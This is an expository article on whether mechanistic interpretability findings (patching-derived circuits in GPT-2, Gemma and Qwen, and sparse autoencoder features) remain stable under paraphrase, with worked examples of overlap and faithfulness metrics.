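# Do mechanistic circuits and sparse autoencoder features survive paraphrase?

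## What are circuits and features, and what would it mean for them to survive paraphrase?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. For language models, it has produced two main kinds of explanation, based on circuits and features. A circuit is a small set of the model's components, usually with the connections between them, that accounts for much of the model's behaviour on some task. Features are directions in the model's internal activity, extracted by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. People can often match them to a concept, such as a famous bridge or a bug in a program.

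For both kinds of explanation, a researcher picks some prompts, looks inside the model while it processes them, and reports which parts were active or mattered. But people can phrase the same request in many ways, and a finding that holds only for those prompts is much narrower than it looks.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks. At each position, an attention head puts weight on ("attends to") certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at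 a time. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

Much of the early work on circuits used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. The model is tiny by present standards, which makes it practical to study its individual parts.

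### How patching yields a circuit

The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and noted that a simple rule solves it: collect the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

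To find out which heads are responsible, researchers use activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. The clean run. Feed in the prompt above and save the output of every component.
2. The corrupted run. Feed in a matched prompt that differs in the information that decides the answer. Here the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John".
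3. The patched run. Feed in the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patched model shifts back towards "Mary", that head carries information the answer depends on. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that leaves it at −3 scores 0, and one that raises it to 0 closes half the gap and scores 0.5. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other head.

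Patching can also be done in the opposite direction, by copying corrupted values into a clean run. This tests whether a component is necessary, whereas copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so both look unimportant in the test for necessity.

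They also stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. In their example, one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, each as the leader of a country. Patching between them reveals the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that do the same thing in both cases, such as one that detects that the answer is a country. So a patching result depends on which prompts are chosen, even before any paraphrasing.

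A single pair of prompts gives a per-prompt circuit. For a task circuit, researchers average the scores over many pairs and keep the components that matter most. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for two names and often a place and an object. They filled the slots at random from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words. Averaging hides differences between templates, so a head that is vital in three templates but has no effect in the other twelve may or may not make it into the circuit, depending on how strong its effect is in those three.

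Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, three of which perform the main steps of the computation. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass that information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that goes to "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the logit difference kept 87% of its original size. This tests faithfulness, meaning how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit responds to the input. The circuit did less well on completeness, since a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than it hurt the full model, or the reverse.

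They did this largely by hand, using a finer variant of patching that follows individual paths between components. A plain sweep over heads recovers less of the circuit. Using the same name swap and logit difference as above, Zhang and Nanda detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. So some instability in circuits comes from the search method, even when the wording is fixed.

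Patching is also slow, because every measurement needs its own run. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges, or connections between components, in GPT-2 small. Their automated search kept 68 of them for a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Attribution patching is the shortcut. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching an edge *e* on the output measure *L* as

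(*e*_corrupted − *e*_clean) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

that is, the change in the edge's activation times the sensitivity of the output to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for all edges at once. The researcher averages it over many prompt pairs and keeps the top *k* edges. The approximation is rough: on one task the estimates correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, the method recovered known circuits better overall than the slower search did.

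This basic version is called edge attribution patching (EAP). Later studies mostly use two refinements. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input, and PEAP adds edges that run from one token position to another.

### How an autoencoder yields features

An attention head is a large part and can serve many purposes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a finer unit. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes one number *f*ᵢ for each feature, setting negative values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector as a weighted sum:

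**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Here **b** is a constant and each **d**ᵢ is the learned direction of one feature. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the original vectors accurately with only a few features active at a time. Templeton and colleagues encouraged this sparsity by penalizing total activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a more direct rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The largest Claude autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average, fewer than 300 were active per token. The rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes.

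A feature initially has a number but no label, so researchers label it by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. For one feature, the top 20 texts were about the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues set that feature to ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

That is good evidence about the texts on which the feature fires, but it doesn't show whether the feature misses texts on which it should fire. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they found such misses hard to measure. They did make one quick check, using the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature fired strongly each time. Translation is a harder test than paraphrase, but this check covers only one feature with an unusually concrete subject.

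Researchers can also patch SAE features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks, which produces a circuit made of features, called a feature circuit.

### Four kinds of rewording

Researchers use "rephrasing" and "paraphrase" for at least four different operations, and a result about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Rewording an instruction is closest to the everyday sense of paraphrase. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade text. They replaced "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" with "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The meaning and the correct answer stayed the same. In a harsher version, they also renamed the prompt's field labels, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:".

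A change of template goes further. The IOI dataset includes both the sentence about the store and "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". The answer is still "Mary" and the same rule produces it, but the second sentence isn't a paraphrase of the first. Templates can also differ in grammar. One common task tests whether a model picks a singular or a plural verb to match the subject. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, illustrate it with "The book on the table", while *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes prompts such as "These students who loved the Borgias", where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Wu and colleagues use "rephrasing variance" for the shift in the circuit that results from changing templates. So one team can report that circuits survive paraphrase and another that they don't, and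 both can be right about the changes they tested.

The words in a prompt can also change while the sentence template stays the same. Replacing "store" with "office" leaves the answer unchanged, while replacing "Mary" with "Alice" changes it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small on IOI, treats names, places, objects and syntactic template as separate variables. Wu and colleagues likewise distinguish template changes from "resampling variance", the shift that appears when a researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution. This shift is a useful baseline because a circuit that changes with the names is unlikely to stay the same under a new template.

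The last operation changes the requested output. Feldhus and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to rate the similarity of two sentences that both described a boy jumping into a lake. It gave them 3 out of 5. When asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether they were similar, it answered "No". The model must produce a different token in each format, so some late part of the computation must differ too. Feldhus and colleagues therefore divide the circuit into a core that both formats share and branches that serve only one, and a change in the branches does not count against the circuit.

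### What "survive" could mean

The proposition to test is that task-level circuits survive a change of surface wording while feature-level findings do not. This is plausible because a task circuit has a few large parts and is averaged over many prompts, so the quirks of individual sentences should average out. Features are narrow and number in the millions, and under a rule like TopK a feature can drop to zero because *k* others scored higher. However, an average over templates may hide that each template has its own circuit, as Wu and colleagues argue. A bridge feature that fires across several languages also does not seem fragile.

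Much depends on the word "survive", which can stand for three separate claims.

A circuit or feature may survive paraphrase in the sense that the same parts appear again. To test this for a circuit, researchers rerun the search on the reworded prompts and compare the two sets of components or edges. For a feature, they check whether it is still active on the reworded text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the probability that a feature stays active its sensitivity. They warn that some features may encode details of vocabulary or syntax, and such a feature should become inactive when a paraphrase removes the detail.

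Alternatively, the original components may still produce the behavior when the prompts are reworded. Testing this requires no new search. The researcher keeps the circuit found on the original prompts, disables everything outside it, and checks whether the model still handles the reworded ones. For a feature, the researcher forces its activation up or down and checks whether the output changes as it did on the original prompts.

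The third claim, that the parts still play the same role, can be true when the first is false. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, called Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of circuit discovery under varied inputs, refers to this possibility of different parts playing the same role. The same parts can also play different roles. Induction heads are known for finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it, but in the IOI circuit their output serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John". A researcher who counted shared heads across two tasks would score that as a match despite the difference in role.

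Heimersheim and Nanda's guidance on patching says that its results support no claims about prompts unlike the ones used. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) makes a similar point about a feature labelled "harmful requests". If the feature fires on all harmful requests, its role can reveal how the model treats them in general, but if it fires on an arbitrary subset, the findings apply only to that subset. The same limit applies to controlling a model by adjusting its circuits or features, since users will write prompts in wordings that no researcher tried.

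The IOI circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues tried to mislead GPT-2 small by repeating the other name too. They inserted "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. The correct answer is still "Mary", but the model now preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from under 1%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate stayed at 0.4%. They had used the circuit to correctly predict a failure outside the original 15 templates. But on these new prompts the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern the original analysis had not examined.

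## How is stability under rewording measured?

Suppose a researcher runs the same circuit search twice, once on a set of prompts and once on reworded versions of them, and keeps the 200 highest-scoring edges each time. The usual way to compare the two results is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of edges that both circuits contain by the number that at least one contains:

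J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits of 200 edges each share 150 edges, each has 50 of its own, so the index is 150 / 250 = 0.60, even though three quarters of each circuit's edges are shared. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score 0.33.

The index also falls when circuits differ in size. A 100-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 400-edge one scores only 0.25. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits of unequal size, so it also measured how much of each circuit the other contained. With more than two circuits, researchers usually average the index over all pairs. One alternative is Reuse@P, which is based on how often parts recur across prompts.

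The same formula works for nodes, the components that the edges connect. Suppose one circuit runs from head A to head C and from head B to head D, while another runs from A to D and from B to C. They use the same four heads, so the node index is 1, but they share no edges, so the edge index is 0. Feldhus and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they split their grammar-rating prompts for Gemma-3-27B into two random halves and found a circuit on each. The circuits overlapped by 34% on edges and 65% on nodes. Their explanation is that a large model has several equivalent routes between the same components, and different prompts put different routes in the top 100.

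### What to compare an overlap with

An overlap of 0.4 could be excellent or terrible, depending on what the same procedure gives when nothing has changed and when everything has.

The lowest reference point is the overlap expected by chance. The open research model Pythia-1b has about 10,000 edges, so two random sets of 200 would share about 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 edges and score 4/396, or about 0.01. Chance overlap is much higher for nodes because models have far fewer of them. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so two random sets of 60 would share about 23 and score 0.24. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) account for chance overlap with a hypergeometric test, which gives the probability that random sets would share at least as many parts as the two circuits do.

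Circuits can easily overlap more than chance, though, since even circuits for different tasks share parts. On GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found node overlaps of at least about 0.25 between every pair of tasks, and edge overlaps that were often between 0.05 and 0.15. If a reworded prompt's circuit resembles the original no more than another task's circuit does, the rewording has changed the circuit a great deal. Overlap between tasks is higher when the tasks are related. Among the grading tasks that Feldhus and colleagues studied, edge overlap was 24–49%, compared with 0.7–5% for randomly picked edges.

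The most useful reference point is the overlap between two circuits found on different samples of the same kind of prompt, which serves as a ceiling. Feldhus and colleagues put it at 65–80% for the tasks on which they tested rewording. It was lower elsewhere, at only 35% for Gemma-3-12B with 145 grammar prompt pairs. On a task about customer reviews, it was 22% with 145 pairs and 46.5% with 500, so some apparent instability comes from having too little data. The comparison is also imperfect because two halves of a dataset contain different sentences, while a rewording test can keep the sentences and change only the instruction.

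An overlap score can mislead without a baseline from repeated runs on the same type of prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* drew the words in its prompts from bands of common and rare words and ran the search three times per band with fresh samples. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands had an average edge overlap of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for circuits from the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore not strong evidence that the model treats rare words differently. These circuits would also fall short of a fixed stability threshold, such as the 0.8 that one proposal sets, even when the task and type of word stayed the same.

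### Does the circuit still do the job?

Overlap can't show whether the old circuit would work on the new prompts. Hanna and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits for the IOI task. The smallest one that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. A circuit can fail because it lacks a few crucial connections, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, no matter how well the rest matches.

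They calculate faithfulness as

(*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

where *b* is the full model's score on the clean prompts and *b*′ its score on the corrupted ones. To get *m*, they run the clean prompts but give every edge outside the circuit the value it had on the corrupted prompt. A result of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's score, and 0 means that it does no better than corrupting everything.

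In their version of IOI, the corrupted prompt replaces the repeated name with a third one, so the model gives the two original names almost equal logits. The logit difference is 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.20 scores (3.20 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 0.84.

The trouble starts when the full model's own effect, *b* − *b*′, is close to zero. Consider two prompts on which the circuit misses the full model's effect by the same amount, 0.5, in opposite directions:

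| | Full model's effect (*b* − *b*′) | Circuit's effect (*m* − *b*′) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.875 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 11 |

The circuit is no further from the model on the second prompt than on the first, even though the second score looks absurd. Wu and colleagues describe a real case in GPT-2 small, on a prompt that tests subject-verb agreement. They measure *un*faithfulness, the distance of the ratio from 1. It was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they allowed more edges. Across prompts, the extreme values tended to occur where the full model's effect was tiny. When they instead measured the gap between the circuit's output and the model's, without dividing, it tended to be smaller on those prompts.

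This is a serious problem for tests of rewording, because the ratio can jump when a paraphrase makes the model less sure of its answer without changing the circuit. Reporting the undivided gap as well would catch this, although the gap is hard to compare between tasks with different scales.

The score also depends on how a researcher averages. In the table, the mean of the two ratios is 5.9. Averaging the effects first and then dividing gives exactly 1, because the two errors cancel. Wang and colleagues averaged first when they reported 87% for the IOI circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score prompt by prompt and got substantially higher averages, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Feldhus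 and colleagues take the median over prompts, which a few extreme ratios can't change much.

### How the researcher switches off the rest

A researcher can ablate (disable) the parts outside a circuit in several ways. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value from one corrupted prompt. The researcher can also ablate whole components or single edges, at every token or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

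These choices can change the conclusion. The 87% for IOI came from mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges, which is closer to the circuit as originally proposed, the median rose well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token lowered them further. Some combinations produced scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

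Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation method, because the ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the prompts, including the information that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation removes that information, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the parts that determine that a name is needed.

The search for a circuit has the same weakness. Zhang and Nanda repeated their name-swap test on IOI, but added random noise to the name's embedding instead of swapping the name. When they measured the probability of the right answer, they no longer found the one Name Mover Head that the swap had revealed, but they did find one of the two Duplicate Token Heads that the swap had missed.

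A fair comparison between wordings needs the same ablation for each, and even that may not be enough. The IOI circuit scored consistently higher on prompts that mention the repeated person first ("John and Mary … John") than on prompts that mention that person second ("Mary and John … John"). Mean ablation complicates the comparison further because Wang and colleagues computed their averages separately for each template and token position. A new template needs new averages, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rises with the number of prompts used to compute them.

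The choice of which edges to keep intact when testing a circuit can also hide changes almost completely. Suppose a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes two of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only those two intact, from source-level evaluation, which keeps all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit. Most circuit studies use something like source-level evaluation. The paper tested the edges shared by its circuits across all word-frequency conditions, on a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was higher under source-level than edge-level evaluation by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest.

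Source-level evaluation can't detect a change in a circuit's edges if the heads and MLP blocks they start from stay the same. The two circuits above, which connected heads A and B to C and D in different ways, would get identical scores because the test would keep every outgoing edge of A and B in both cases. Showing that a circuit's edges survive rewording therefore requires the edge-level test.

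### Measuring a feature

The simplest test for a single feature is whether it still fires after the text is paraphrased, which Huang and colleagues measure with a sensitivity score. If a feature fires on 200 texts and stays active on the paraphrases of 130 of them, its sensitivity is 0.65. Like circuit overlap, sensitivity needs to be compared with chance, because a feature that fires on half of all text would stay active about half the time by luck. Huang and colleagues therefore report rare, medium and common features separately. A rare feature is active on between 0.5% and 5% of a separate sample, and a common one on at least 50%.

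Tian and colleagues use the same word for a looser test. They collect 15 snippets of text that activate a feature, ask a language model to write ten new texts like them, and measure the share on which the feature fires. The new texts resemble the old ones but don't restate them, so a miss might only mean that the language model failed to reproduce what the snippets had in common. To check, they showed people 62 texts on which a feature had failed to fire. The judges rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it, so most misses do seem to be failures of the feature. However, the method excludes many features, because a feature must have enough examples in two million tokens and must still fire when those examples are cut short. In an autoencoder with a million features, 79% of the features failed these conditions.

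Checking only whether a feature fires can miss a large drop in its activation. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, subtract a feature's activation on the original prompt from its activation on the altered one. They average the absolute values of these changes so that a rise of 2 on one variant and a fall of 2 on another don't cancel out. They also measure direction: with five variants, a feature counts as moving consistently if its activation changes in the same direction on at least four.

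In a TopK autoencoder, only the *k* highest-scoring features can be active. Huang and colleagues call the distance between an active feature's score and the cut-off its active margin. If the cut-off is 1.30, a feature at 1.31 has a margin of 0.01, and a slight change in wording could push it out of the top *k*. When a feature becomes inactive, they also record whether it fell out of the top *k* or stayed in it with a score of zero or less, which the autoencoder sets to zero.

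Finally, one can compare all the active features at once. The Jaccard index works here too: if 60 features are active on each wording and 40 of them are the same, the index is 40/80 = 0.5. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists of activations and so gives strong features more weight. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 on both wordings, and three others with a strength of 1 are replaced by three different ones of the same strength. The cosine similarity is 0.97, while the Jaccard index is 1/7, or 0.14. Cosine similarity may be a reasonable choice for checking whether the main topic is still represented, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular weak feature is still active.

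### Matching up the tokens

Many of these comparisons require knowing which token in one prompt corresponds to which token in the other. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded their grammar instruction, for example, the word "sentence" moved from the end to the middle. If a head reads from the last word of the original instruction, it isn't obvious which token to check for the same behaviour in the reworded one.

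The search can avoid the problem because patching compares each clean prompt only with its own corrupted version. Zhang and Nanda replace words without changing the prompt's length, and Feldhus and colleagues also match lengths within each pair. The problem arises when researchers compare circuits from different wordings. To make these circuits comparable, Feldhus and colleagues discard the positions and check only whether the same components are connected in the same direction. This can overstate stability, because a head that takes information from the instruction in one wording and from the sentence under review in the other would count as a match.

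In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) divide each prompt into labelled spans with similar meanings across examples, such as the subject of a sentence, and track edges between spans instead of between token positions. A language model can write and apply the labels automatically. The researchers designed the method for datasets whose examples vary in length, and it should extend to paraphrases as long as each span has a counterpart. If a rewording merges two spans or drops one, some edges have no match.

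To measure the stability of features, Mei and Ma keep a stretch of the original text intact, change the surrounding text, and measure at the same token inside that stretch. This works well for added context or formatting, but a true paraphrase may replace the word on which the feature fired. The alternative is to count a feature as active if it fires anywhere in the new text, but then a longer paraphrase gives it more chances to fire.

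## Does rewording an instruction change the circuit that patching finds?

Rewording an instruction usually changes only part of the circuit that patching finds. Two studies reran the circuit search on paraphrased prompts. The circuits for different wordings generally shared more than half of their edges but were rarely identical, and the size of the change depended on the model and on which words the researchers replaced.

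### Rewording a grading prompt

Feldhus and colleagues ran the more direct test, using models that grade text. They paired prompts that deserve different ratings and measured the model's expected rating for each, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives them. A model that puts 70% on a rating of 4 and 30% on a 5 has an expected rating of 4.3. They then used PEAP to estimate how much each edge contributes to the difference in expected rating between the two prompts.

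They did this for Gemma-3-12B and for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on three tasks: rating how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are, and how far one sentence follows from another (entailment). After finding a circuit with the original prompts, they repeated the search on two rewordings. The mild one changed only the instruction, for example by turning the question about grammar into a command. The harsher one also renamed the field labels, so in the entailment task "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" became "Statement A:" and "Statement B:".

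The table gives the percentage overlap in edges (Jaccard index) between the circuit found with the original wording and the circuit found with each rewording. The first column of numbers instead gives the overlap between circuits found on two random halves of the data, with the wording unchanged.

| Model and task | Two halves, top 100 | Instruction reworded, top 100 | Labels renamed too, top 100 | Instruction reworded, top 200 | Labels renamed too, top 200 |
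|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 73.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 | 66.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen, entailment | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 | 74.9 | 52.4 |
| Gemma, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 | 55.0 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 | 54.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemma, entailment | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 | 53.5 | 44.4 |

At 200 edges, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction overlap by 66–75% on Qwen and 53–55% on Gemma. If the circuits are equal in size, an overlap score of 75% means that they share about 86% of their edges, and a score of 53% means about 70%. Renaming the labels as well lowers the overlap to 42–56%. Feldhus and colleagues report this further drop as 10–25 points. At 200 edges, the drop is 17–24 points on Qwen and 5–13 on Gemma, so their range fits Qwen better.

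Smaller circuits can change much more. With only 50 edges, the overlap for the similarity task on Qwen fell to 17.7% when the labels changed, so the two circuits shared roughly 30% of their edges. Fifty edges can be enough to perform a task, so this change may not just be noise from too strict a cut-off. On Gemma, restoring the top 50 edges recovered the model's full effect on the similarity task, yet those edges overlapped by only about 42% with the top 50 for either rewording.

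Labels may matter so much because the model gathers information at them. Feldhus and colleagues' diagrams show some components working at tokens of the instruction and at labels such as "Sentence". On the similarity task, they also found activity concentrating at the question mark that ends the instruction, with several heads carrying information from there towards the rating. Rewording the question as a command would remove that token.

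Moving the same computation to a different token shouldn't lower the overlap by itself, because the comparison ignores token positions. However, PEAP ranks the edges by position before the researchers discard the positions. If a longer label replaces a one-token label, an effect that ran through one position may spread over several, and each edge could then fall below the cut-off. Some of the drop in overlap from new labels could therefore come from the ranking, even if the model's computation is much the same as before.

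### Compared with new sentences or a new task

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does. They base this on a split-half overlap of 65–80% for the six combinations of model and task, but in their detailed results the overlap is only 34.9% for the grammar task on Gemma and just below 65% in the two entailment cases.

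Sample size may explain the entailment scores. To compare models fairly, the team limited the split-half test to the number of pairs that all the models had. For entailment, this was 186 pairs, while the full set had up to 500. Sample size is unlikely to explain the grammar score, because that task had at most 200 pairs and the split-half test used 145 of them.

At 100 edges, rewording an instruction changes the circuit only slightly more, on average, than resampling the data does. The average score over the six combinations is 65% for two halves of the data and 62% for a reworded instruction. Individual combinations vary widely, with the reworded circuit scoring 8–18 points below the split-half score in four of them and 12 and 21 points above it in the other two. When the labels change too, the average drops to 42%, which is clearly worse than resampling.

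The overlap between the original and reworded circuits can exceed the supposed ceiling by 21 points because the two halves used to set that ceiling contain different sentences. The real ceiling is 100%, since the method gives the same scores to the same prompts every time and the circuits would be identical if wording had no effect. The missing 38% is therefore an effect of wording, but it's no bigger than the effect of choosing other sentences, which researchers already tolerate when they publish a circuit from one dataset.

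On Gemma, 200-edge circuits for different grading tasks overlap by 16–42%, while circuits for the same task with the original and new labels overlap by 42–50%. Changing the labels therefore alters the circuit less than changing the task does, but in the worst case only barely.

The results are less reassuring for components. Feldhus and colleagues write that node overlap stays above 45% in every case, which they take to mean that the model uses the same components even where the edges shift. However, node overlap is only 38.5% on Gemma's grammar task with new labels and 50 edges. This is a small error, and all their other scores exceed 45%.

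A more serious problem is that different tasks share just as many components. With 200 edges, Gemma's original and relabelled circuits have a node overlap of about 58% on each task. Its circuits for grammar and entailment overlap by 61%, and those for entailment and similarity by 62%. A list of components can therefore look stable under rewording because Gemma uses much the same components for all of these tasks. Chance alone can't explain the overlap, since random sets of components in a related comparison rarely overlapped by more than about 10%. The overlap is evidence that the tasks share components for grading, but it is weak evidence about whether the circuit for a particular task survived rewording.

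### A shared core and its branches

Feldhus and colleagues propose that the core shared by the rating and yes-or-no circuits makes the judgment. They call this core the Latent Evaluator. In their account, the branches, called Task Formatters, then turn the judgment into the kind of token the prompt requires. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma's grammar circuits, three were shared, nine were only in the rating circuit and five were only in the yes-or-no circuit.

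To test the core, they set the outputs of its components to zero. If the core is used only for judging, this should ruin the grading and leave the model's factual knowledge mostly intact. In four of the five models, removing the core generally damaged knowledge less than removing an equal number of random components, while removing its edges step by step made the ratings collapse. In Gemma-3-12B, the exception, accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 79% to 18% when the core was removed and to 56% when random components were removed, so the core's components evidently have other functions besides judging.

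Another test copied the core's activations from a prompt that earned five stars into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally get a "No". On Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped the answer at least 99% of the time for entailment and similarity. On Gemma, it flipped the answer for 50% of similarity prompts, 15% of grammar prompts and 4% of entailment prompts. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the formatters, because steering the model along a single direction in the same components could still shift its ratings. They acknowledge that the core's activity may instead depend on the format.

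If this account is right, rewording should have a milder effect than a new answer format. The reworded instruction still asks for a number from 1 to 5, so there is no obvious reason for either the core or the rating branch to change. The overlap scores can't confirm this because they cover the rating circuit as a whole, and the lost edges might come from either part. They also don't show whether the original circuit would still produce the right ratings on the reworded prompts.

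Still, Qwen's circuits change less than the other model's when the instruction is reworded, and Qwen's core also transfers well between formats. This may be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only two models and few alternative wordings.

### A circuit as an estimate

If new sentences change a circuit as much as new wording does, a single published circuit is an estimate from one sample, like an opinion poll. Circuits are usually published without the margin of error a pollster would give, and Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers should report one.

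On their view, an edge has no single fixed importance. It has a different effect *s*ᵢ on each prompt, and the researcher estimates the average effect from a sample of *n* prompts:

*ŝ* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The circuit consists of the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. A different sample gives slightly different averages, so edges near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit. Méloux and colleagues call this "variance". They use "robustness" for a circuit's stability when the researcher changes the analysis itself, such as the formula for scoring edges.

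How much edges get reshuffled depends on how widely their effects vary. The coefficient of variation measures this as the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges one at a time in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the coefficient was often around 0.5. With attribution patching, a fast approximation, it often exceeded 1. The approximation therefore adds noise to effects that already vary a good deal between prompts.

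Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, even with a coefficient of variation of 1. The standard error of the average over *n* prompts is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so it is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and 1% with 10,000. In a sample of 100, an edge with a true average of 1.00 would typically score between 0.90 and 1.10. It could easily swap ranks with an edge at 0.95, but hardly with one at 0.30. More data therefore removes much of the noise, except among edges with nearly equal scores.

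More data won't remove real differences between prompts. If half the prompts rely on one edge and half on another, both edges will get a middling average score. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish noise caused by the approximation from real variation in what the model does.

### Paraphrases, new prompts and resampled prompts

To see how far this affects whole circuits, they applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and to two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. One version had extra training to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years. For each of these they varied the prompts in three ways and compared the resulting circuits pair by pair:

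- **Bootstrap resampling.** They drew prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. The average Jaccard index was 0.561.
- **New datasets.** They generated fresh prompts of the same kind. The average was 0.790.
- **Paraphrasing.** They replaced the prompts with reworded versions. The average was 0.799.

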